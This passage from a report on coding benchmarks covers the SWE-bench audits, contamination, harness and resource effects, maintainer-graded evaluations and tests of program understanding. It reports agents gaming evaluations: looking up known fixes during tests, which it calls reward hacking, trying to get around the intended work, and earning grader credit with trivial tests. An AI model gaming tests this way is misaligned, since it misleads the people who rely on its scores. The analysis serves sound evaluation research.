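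SWE-bench Verified still contained many small repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks needed changes to only one or two lines. The replacement it introduces, built at the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. It excludes trivial edits and takes at most 100 tasks from any one project. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files.

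They also had people rewrite the task descriptions to add missing context, a list of requirements based on the hidden tests and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would call. These additions make the marking fairer, but they also give the model information that a programmer would otherwise have to work out. In the clinic, somebody had to notice that the reminder emails had the same fault, whereas a Pro description would probably list it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how well a model carries out a detailed request, not how well it resolves an unclear one.

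SWE-Bench Pro divides its tasks into three sets to limit contamination. The public set has 731 tasks from projects under copyleft licences, whose terms discourage companies from using the code in commercial training data. Another 858 tasks stay private for later checks, and 276 come from private codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. The licences are only a deterrent, so the private code gives better protection.

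In September 2025 the best model on the public set, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the tasks. On the startups' code no model solved more than 17.8%, and GPT-5 solved 15.7%, down from 41.8% on the public set. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases. The models' familiarity with the public projects could also explain some of it, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes.

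### OpenAI's audit of Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. At least six engineers independently examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked each fault they reported. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that 59.4% of the 138 problems had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person.

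The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that pass only if the patch matches details missing from the description. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a model that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that wasn't in the description. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs, but the task description included only one of them. Models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two. The tests for the clinic's fix would have the same fault if they covered the reminder emails, because the bug report mentions only the confirmation.

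The figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to Verified as a whole, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had struggled with. It found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If the other 418 were all sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. But the problems that o3 solved reliably, which OpenAI didn't audit, are the most likely to have tests so weak that wrong patches pass.

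OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One, from Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's description, gold patch and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and a second one checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much in its questions. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks:

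- GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch for a Django task from a fragment of its description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another patch had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and gave details of the description and the patch, including line numbers.

These results prove that the models had trained on at least some of the material. They don't show how much this raised their scores, since a model that can recall a patch when asked may not use that memory when it works on the bug. But contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. When a test depends on a name that the description leaves out, a model that remembers the original patch has a large advantage over one that doesn't. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs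 of contamination.

### The audit of Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, after an audit of the 731 public tasks, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and marked 286 tasks as suspect. Two separate reviews followed. In one, Codex agents investigated each suspect task several times inside its repository, running tests and checking whether nearby code cleared up apparent ambiguities, before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis.

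The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the set, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. It sorted the faults into four types, each of which could affect the clinic's task:

| Fault | In the clinic's task |
|---|---|
| The tests are too strict | They call a new function by a name that the description never gives |
| The description leaves out something that the tests check | The tests cover reminder emails and the description doesn't mention them |
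| The tests check too little | They try only a winter date, so a patch that always subtracts six hours passes and is wrong all summer |
| The description is misleading | It tells the programmer to change the shared date helper, which breaks the invoices |

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome. It reported a best score of 80.3% on the public tasks, which the technology site Tech Jack Solutions attributes to a rival's model, Claude Fable 5. The site lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. But OpenAI was also retracting its own advice, and outside engineers found more faults than its agents did. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because it found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

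Progress on Pro may also have been slower than OpenAI describes. OpenAI reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but Deng and colleagues' results already included a score of 43.6% in September 2025. Measured from that score, the rise is about a third smaller.

### Passing a broken task

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so the model passed at least 75 broken tasks even if it solved every sound one. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed about 126 of the 219 broken ones, more than half.

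Tests that check too little offer an innocent explanation, since an incomplete patch can pass them. They can't account for all the passes, though. The two reviews counted different numbers of such tasks, and each count leaves some passes over:

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
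| Tasks whose main fault is weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Fewest passes on tasks with other faults | about 26 | about 36 |

So at least a couple of dozen passes came on tasks with a fault that should make passing harder or a matter of luck. Some of these passes may reflect real skill. A model that has read the clinic's code may notice that every conversion function's name begins with `to_local` and follow that pattern to the name the tests use. Many projects have such conventions, and picking them up is part of system comprehension. The reviewers may also have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could solve. When the agents and the engineers agreed that a task was faulty, they agreed on the type of fault only 74% of the time.

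A model may also pass a task because it remembered the original patch or found it while working. It is impossible to tell these cases from a sound repair by the score alone. So a model could lead another by ten points on Pro and be no better at the tasks that test programming fairly. Rescoring the models without the broken tasks would give a more useful comparison than the published ranking.

### The harness, the computer and chance

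Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the tasks, such as the harness. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks that Surge AI used to measure its training, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's harness and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers. Claude Fable 5 drops less, from 83.1% in Anthropic's harness to 80.4% in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 is therefore slightly ahead when each model runs in its own company's harness, but Fable 5 is ahead when both run in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so neither lead is certain.

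Using a common harness makes models easier to compare, but it may suit some of them badly. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that finding out what the best systems can do requires testing them in leading products such as Claude Code, even though this makes the results less reproducible.

Scores also depend on the computing resources an agent is given. The agent works inside a container, a sealed environment whose memory and processing power can be limited. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with everything else unchanged. Under the strictest setting, which stopped any container as soon as it exceeded its specified limit, 5.8% of attempts ended in technical errors. With no limit, 0.5% did, and the score was six points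 higher.

Up to about three times the specified allowance, extra memory mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway, so the score hardly rose. Beyond that, it let the agent solve tasks in ways that had been impossible. On a statistics task, for instance, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard tools, which fills a small container before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and succeed in either setting. Tightening the limit therefore shifts the advantage from making good use of available resources to programming economically. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than three points unless the evaluators have published matching set-ups.

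Evaluators don't all run the same tasks from *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 because they don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. A model that solves 75% of those 477 tasks would score 71.6% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

Scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The score of the same model in the same harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Many papers report a single run and treat an improvement of two or three points as real.

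### Looking up the fix

A contaminated model reproduces an answer from its training data, but an agent can also find the answer during the test, which is a form of reward hacking. SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro use real bugs that developers fixed years ago, and the fixes are still on the public web. Some of the benchmarks' containers also included the project's later history, which contains the fix.

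In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, studied how access to known fixes affects scores on Pro. Jain used a second model to review all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts. It classified 63% of the successes as cases where the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Jain removed the later project history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

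That fall is much smaller than the amount of copying would suggest. The agent had retrieved roughly 400 fixes, but it passed only about 100 fewer tasks once the sources were blocked. It could apparently solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up, and looked them up because that was quicker and nothing prevented it. The restrictions may also have hampered honest work, since programmers often consult documentation online. Jain notes that the amount of hacking depends on the instructions. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than a point, and GPT models generally lost less than recent Claude models. Cursor's own model lost 20.7 points, more than any other in the study, so it is hard to dismiss the result as advertising.

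Tech Jack Solutions gives another figure for Opus 4.8 on Pro, 69.2%, taken from an Anthropic model report. The model therefore has scores of 69%, 73% and 87% on the same benchmark, and the widest gap between them is larger than the usual difference between rival models.

Evaluators now take precautions against cheating. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, altered Pro's official container so that agents could not find answers in the project's history. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* scores any attempt that relies on a solution from the internet as zero, and requires a full record of every passing attempt. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reviewed the tests and containers of its 20 very long tasks for possible loopholes, but agents still tried to get around the intended work in 13.8% of attempts.

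### The tests now in use

Benchmark makers have responded by writing new tasks instead of collecting old ones. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no public fix to remember or look up. Agents have no internet access, and handwritten tests check the software's behavior without depending on function names. Artificial Analysis has adopted DeepSWE in place of Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Other makers have changed the grading criteria because maintainers often reject patches that pass the tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes one benchmark that grades whether a patch is fit to merge.

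Tasks have also become much longer. In SWE-Marathon, an average attempt uses 27 million tokens, and in June 2026 the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. FrontierSWE, made by the company Proximal, has even longer tasks. When Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* introduced the first version, agents averaged 11 hours per task and failed almost all of them.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the second version, from September 2026, which has 34 tasks. They include training a model to forecast the weather, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity, and rewriting Git, the program that records the history of most software projects, in another programming language. An agent has up to 20 hours per task. All models run in the same simple harness at their highest reasoning setting, which removes one source of variation. Each model attempts every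 task five times.

FrontierSWE v2 scores each task from 0% to 100%, and the main score is the average over all tasks and attempts. This suits work that an agent can partly complete or keep improving, such as a weather forecast. But it also makes the main score harder to interpret, because a model that scores 50% may have finished half of the tasks perfectly or got halfway through all of them, and the difference would matter to an employer. The leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five attempts, which at least shows how reliable a model is.

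Terminal-Bench handles faulty tasks differently, by continuing to repair them. Agents work by typing commands, and the tests check the final state of the system. When *Terminal-Bench* introduced version 2.0, with 89 tasks, the best systems scored below 65%. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, later found defects in 28 of the 89, about the same proportion as OpenAI found in Pro. After they fixed the defects and retested 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean no change. The defects had distorted the scores far more than the ranking, which is somewhat reassuring about flawed benchmarks in general. Pro's ranking may still be distorted, though, because many agents could look up the answers and did so to very different degrees.

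The repaired version, 2.1, soon became too easy to show differences between the leading models. By October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) showed the top four models within three points of one another, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6%. Version 3.0 had replaced it in July with 74 harder tasks, and the best models initially scored about 34% on them. Before accepting a task, Terminal-Bench's reviewers have one agent try to solve it, another run the reference solution and a third try to cheat. The tests run in a separate container that the agent never enters, so it can't tamper with them. Agents have open internet access but are told not to look for solutions, and the makers report that this instruction works surprisingly well.

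Version 4.0, the current one, followed in August. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks, including two that every current model always solved and two whose solutions had become public, and corrected 19 others. They also gave every task a limit of eight hours and enough memory and processing power that the allowance should no longer affect the result, following Anthropic's method. That leaves 66 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists results for models released up to the end of September 2026, with these at the top and two earlier models for comparison:

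| Model | Released (2026) | Harness | Score | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Claude Code | 64.8% ± 3.1 | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Claude Code | 61.8% ± 2.9 | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Codex | 58.2% ± 2.8 | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | Codex | 58.2% ± 3.1 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Claude Code | 57.9% ± 3.8 | $6,200 |
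| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Claude Code | 44.5% ± 3.8 | $7,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Claude Code | 23.6% ± 3.6 | $6,500 |

The top two models are too close to rank with confidence, and so are the next three. Every model in the table ran in its own company's harness, so each score reflects both the model and the harness. Terminal-Bench tasks now produce work such as musical scores, mechanical designs and mathematical proofs as well as software, so a high score is better evidence that a model can do many kinds of work through a terminal than that it can maintain a large codebase.

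Opus 5.5 scores 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 65% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also has the highest score, 16.6%, on SWE-bench CLI, which tests changes across several files and for which Snorkel AI also publishes results. Changes over time on one fixed set of tasks are easier to interpret. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, in Anthropic's harness, the company's best score rose from 44.5% with Fable 5 to 64.8% with Opus 5.5, released 15 weeks later.

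## Grading by the people who maintain the code

A patch can pass every hidden test and still be something the project doesn't want, as with the clinic programmer's first attempt. Some evaluators have measured how often this happens by showing AI-written patches to maintainers. Others have had maintainers write their standards in advance as a rubric, a list of criteria that a program or a model can apply.

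### METR's study of merge decisions

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported how often maintainers would accept patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones.

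The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would any pull request. But they couldn't run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. For each patch, the maintainers chose between accepting it and requesting changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to something they would merge.

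The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. On average they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so small matters on which maintainers differ probably explain many of the refusals. METR therefore reports each model's score as a share of the human figure. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, since every human patch passes the tests.

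After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. The five models passed the tests on a little over 55% of the tasks. Maintainers would have merged the models' patches on a little over 20% of the tasks, or about 32% after the adjustment. So maintainers would not have merged roughly half the patches that passed the tests.

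Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers are as likely to turn down a good AI patch as a good human one. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Given sampling error, the true figure could be from about 55% to 81%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. But even at 55%, the models' adjusted average would be about 40%, still about 17 points below their test scores. The gap was also about as large when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single person made all the decisions.

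Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more cases where its patch passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. With Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, which covers faults such as wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

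It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model when it was released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

METR also converted both kinds of score into a time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures involve extrapolation because most tasks in Verified are similar in length, but the choice of grader clearly makes a large difference.

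METR doesn't regard these results as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent submitted one patch and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR expects better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The study used one harness, and the newest model it tested dates from September 2025, so its percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Its more lasting finding is that a test score and a merge rate can differ by a factor of two on the same patches.

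### Do the tests also reject good patches?

In its scores, METR counts every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would refuse. To check this assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a patch worth merging for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark seems to contradict this finding, because more than half of the audited problems had tests that could fail a correct patch.

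The samples were very different. OpenAI examined only problems that its o3 model had struggled with, and problems with unfair tests are especially likely to be among them. METR's 31 patches were written by several models and came from a pilot and a later check, and weaker models also fail many tasks whose tests are fair. OpenAI's published examples came from pylint, SymPy and Django, none of which METR's maintainers work on. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample of 27, one case would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

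The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular patch. The maintainers accepted only about four in ten of the AI patches that had passed the tests. If unfair tests had rejected correct patches on seven of the 27 issues, and the maintainers applied the same standard to those patches, they would have accepted about three. Finding only one that they would accept would not be very surprising.

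If METR underestimated these wrongful rejections, its 24-point gap is too large. If 10% of the failed patches deserved merging, for example, the models' adjusted scores would rise by about six points and the gap would shrink to about 18. The studies are therefore compatible. Tests can reject good patches and accept bad ones, and for the models METR studied, accepting bad patches was the larger error.

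### How FrontierCode turns review into a score

Having maintainers read every patch is slow, and they may judge the same patch differently on another day. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describe a benchmark that collects maintainers' judgement beforehand. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks set in 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

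FrontierCode gives an agent a short request and the project's guidelines on testing and style. Its task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and the agent has to find out the rest from the code, so FrontierCode tests system comprehension more than Pro does. Some tasks combine the work of several pull requests, and others begin with a free-form request from the maintainer.

For each task, the maintainer writes criteria and marks each one as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a criterion that a patch must meet before the maintainer would merge it, such as producing correct results, running fast enough or leaving unrelated files unchanged. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

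In the clinic example, the blockers might be showing the right date in the emails and leaving the invoices unchanged, together worth 80%. The non-blockers might be reusing the existing conversion function, worth 15%, and choosing clear names, worth 5%. A patch that fixes the emails but duplicates the conversion function would score 85%. A patch that breaks the invoices would score zero, however well written it was.

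Ordinary hidden tests cover most questions of correctness, and the project's own tools check formatting and style. Lu and colleagues add three further methods:

- They run the agent's own tests on the old code, where the tests must fail. A test for the clinic's email that only checks whether it contains a date would pass on the old code, and so would not count. But a test can also fail there for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that the patch introduced, so this check sets a minimum standard.
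- They limit the scope of a patch, by listing the files it may change, capping the number of changed lines, or having a model check that the changes stay within one part of a file. Such a limit could rule out changing the clinic's shared date helper.
- They use a language model to adapt the hidden tests, or the application's code, to names and wording in the agent's solution. This keeps a correct patch from failing over a function's name, as in the pylint task. It also creates a risk, since a model that adapts a test too freely could let a wrong solution through.

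A language model grades qualities that no test can settle, such as whether the code follows the project's usual design, by comparing the patch with a written criterion. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If this valid solution fails, the rubric is too rigid. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread across the scale.

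### Working code that a maintainer would refuse

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The program prints warnings in many places, and the maintainer wants them all to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and write to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. The agent has to write the function, find every warning in the project and change it to use the function.

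Some warnings are several lines long. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and wrote the others directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
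std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print identical text, so a test that compares the output can't distinguish them. But if the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the first version will send the whole warning to the file, while the second will send only the first line and still print the rest on the screen. Somebody will then have to find and repair every such warning. Opus 4.8's patch was meant to put decisions about warnings in one place, and it only partly did that. The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

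This example shows what tests miss and how harsh the scoring can be. Some maintainers would merge the patch and correct the extra lines themselves, or leave a comment and get a revised version within minutes. An agent taking FrontierCode never receives that comment, a limitation the benchmark shares with METR's study.

### From 13.4% to 49.1%

FrontierCode has three nested sets of tasks. Extended contains all 150, Main the hardest 100, and Diamond the hardest 50. When Lu and colleagues introduced the benchmark on 8 June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best Diamond score, 13.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 a day later, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that it scored 29.3%. Republic World's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Challenges GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro* identifies this as a Diamond score and lists GPT-5.5 at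 5.7%, close enough to Cognition's figure to suggest that the two sets of results are comparable.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 has only the Main and Extended sets, and scores a run as zero if the agent unfairly consulted a source containing the solution. Epoch AI lists version 2.0 as a separate benchmark. In November, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, without naming a set.

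| Version | Set | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (June 2026) | Diamond | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| Original | Diamond | Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% |
| Original | Main | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| Original | Extended | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| 2.0 (reported November 2026) | Not named | Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% |
| 2.0 | Not named | Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% |
| 2.0 | Not named | GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
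| 2.0 | Not named | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| 2.0 | Not named | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

The choice of tasks alone can move a model's score by nearly 40 points, so the difference between 13.4% and 49.1% does not measure five months of progress. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the easiest of the three sets, higher than Fable 5.2's score on version 2.0. The three June scores imply that Opus 4.8 averaged roughly 87% on the 50 easiest tasks, 55% on the middle 50 and 13% on the hardest 50.

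Scores are comparable within one version and task set. On the original Diamond tasks, Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks earlier. On version 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 16.7 points higher than Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. Both comparisons show fast progress on work that has to meet a maintainer's standards, and they are better evidence about recent models than METR's data. However, both involve only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic reported the second one itself.

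Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on the original Extended set and that 57.6% of its patches met every blocker. If both figures come from the same runs, patches that met the blockers earned about 93% of the available marks on average. Almost all the lost marks therefore came from patches that a maintainer would have refused, rather than from minor matters of style.

### Whose standards, and who can check them

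Maintainers disagree about what to merge, as METR's 68% for human patches shows. A rubric makes grading more consistent because every patch for a task is judged by the same criteria, but those criteria reflect one maintainer's opinion. FrontierCode also lacks a human baseline like METR's. A task's author can write a solution that earns full marks, but the author also wrote the rubric. A skilled programmer who saw only the short request might miss several blockers too. An employer therefore can't use Fable 5.2's 49.1% to judge how it compares with a competent new contributor.

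Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private to prevent contamination, and let other model makers use the evaluation. Keeping them private is sensible after what happened to Verified and Pro, but outsiders found the faults in those benchmarks because they could read the tasks. For FrontierCode, they have to rely on Cognition's own checks. Cognition reports a false positive rate (wrong solutions that pass) 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Elsewhere in the announcement, it gives 81% as the reduction in all misclassifications, which would include correct solutions that fail.

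Cognition also has a commercial interest, since it sells Devin and, according to its *Research* page, trains models for software engineering. It could design a benchmark around the strengths of its own products, or train its models on similar tasks. It also depends on other companies' models, and OpenAI quoted praise for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post from Silas Alberti, a Cognition employee who helped make FrontierCode. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and the leading models in June came from other companies. An independent group could remove most of the doubt by running the same tasks and having its own maintainers check a sample of the results.

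### Model graders and open-ended improvement

Another problem is that a language model used as a grader may reward code that looks professional over code that is useful. *SWE-Prometheus* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this, from a benchmark that relies much more heavily on model graders. The benchmark gives an agent a repository and a general instruction to make the project easier to maintain without changing what it does. There is no bug report, so the agent has to work out what to improve.

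Two model graders separately rate the project from 1 to 5 in six areas, before and after the agent's work: tests, automatic quality checks, documentation, structure, ease of installation, and the safety of outside software that the project uses. They base their ratings on the results of commands run in a clean environment. For each area, the improvement is

(new rating − old rating) / (5 − old rating)

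and the overall score is the average across areas. Going from 2 to 4 earns 2/3, or about 0.67, while going from 4 to 5 earns 1, because the agent has closed the whole remaining gap. Areas that already have a 5 don't count towards the average. Separate tests check that the program still behaves as before, and the average excludes any attempt that breaks something.

The graders agreed exactly on 57 of 60 ratings when they rated ten repositories that nobody had changed. To see whether the ratings measured something useful, Wu and colleagues wrote a fixed template that adds standard files to any project without reading it. The template scored 0.272 on those ten repositories, higher than two of the ten models tested. In one project, the template's only test was `assert True`, which passes whatever the program does. That test helped the score, while a tool for finding faults in the code still reported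 117 errors.

So two graders can agree and still give credit for work of little value. FrontierCode guards against tests that always pass by requiring a test to fail on the old code. It also tests its own rubrics by trying to cheat them, which should catch other tricks. But SWE-Prometheus shows why a score from model graders needs to be compared with the score of a patch that took no understanding to write. Only Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash clearly beat the better of two such template patches on most of the ten repositories. Claude Opus 5 beat it on five and lost on four.

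Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash also tied for the highest average, 0.576, on the 22 repositories that all ten models attempted. But Kimi K3 broke existing behaviour in one repository and GLM-5.3-Flash in five. If a broken project counts as no improvement, their scores become 0.550 and 0.445. Each model attempted each repository only once, and Wu and colleagues calculate that the benchmark can reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 or more, so most neighbouring models in the ranking are too close to separate.

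Nearly all the models improved the tests in most projects, but code structure was the weakest or joint-weakest area for eight of the ten. An agent can add a test file or a page of documentation to almost any repository, but to reorganise the code safely it has to understand how the parts depend on one another. Kimi K3 improved the structure in 76% of its valid attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 67%, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

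## Tests of whether a model understands a program or a running system

When an agent reorganises a project badly, the finished code rarely shows whether the agent misread how the parts fit together or understood them and chose a poor design. Evaluators therefore measure system comprehension separately from code writing, by asking models to predict what a program will do, answer questions about a repository, trace a failure to its cause, or find security flaws that nobody has reported.

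### Predicting what a program does

CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Given a function and an input, a model has to state the output. In a second version of the task, it gets the output and has to supply an input that produces it. The makers kept only functions that a programmer at undergraduate level could work out mentally, as *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Here is a function of about that difficulty:

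```python
def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        total = x - total
    return total
```

What does `f([3, 1, 4, 1, 5])` return? The loop runs once for each number:

| x | total before | total after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| 4 | −2 | 4 − (−2) = 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 − 6 = −5 |
| 5 | −5 | 5 − (−5) = 10 |

The answer is 10. Anyone who assumes from the name `total` that the function adds up the numbers will answer 14. A shortcut is to start from the last number and alternately subtract and add, which gives 5 − 1 + 4 − 1 + 3 = 10. A person who sees this understands the function better than one who works through the table step by step, but both get the same mark.

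By the end of 2025, CRUXEval had become too easy for the leading models. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99% on it. They then gave each program ten altered inputs. Gemini 3 Pro predicted every output correctly for 97% of the programs, but GPT-5.2 did so for only 56%.

On the inputs that made the program crash, GPT-5.2 named the right error only 15% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 49%. CRUXEval's instructions ask for an output value and don't mention errors. When the instructions said that the program might fail and gave an example, GPT-5.2 reached 81% and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Most of the wrong answers were therefore due to instructions that didn't present an error as an acceptable answer, rather than to a failure to understand crashes.

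A model can also predict a program's final output correctly while being wrong about the steps that lead to it. The REval benchmark therefore tests whether a model can predict which lines will run and what values the variables will hold as the program runs. The model's score drops if it answers a later question correctly after failing an earlier one.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction on longer programs, with 400 cases in Python and C++. Most of the programs are solutions to programming contests. For each case, a model predicts the program's output for one input that takes few steps and another that takes many. It also predicts the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after the loop ends. The models had no tools and one attempt at each question.

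| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
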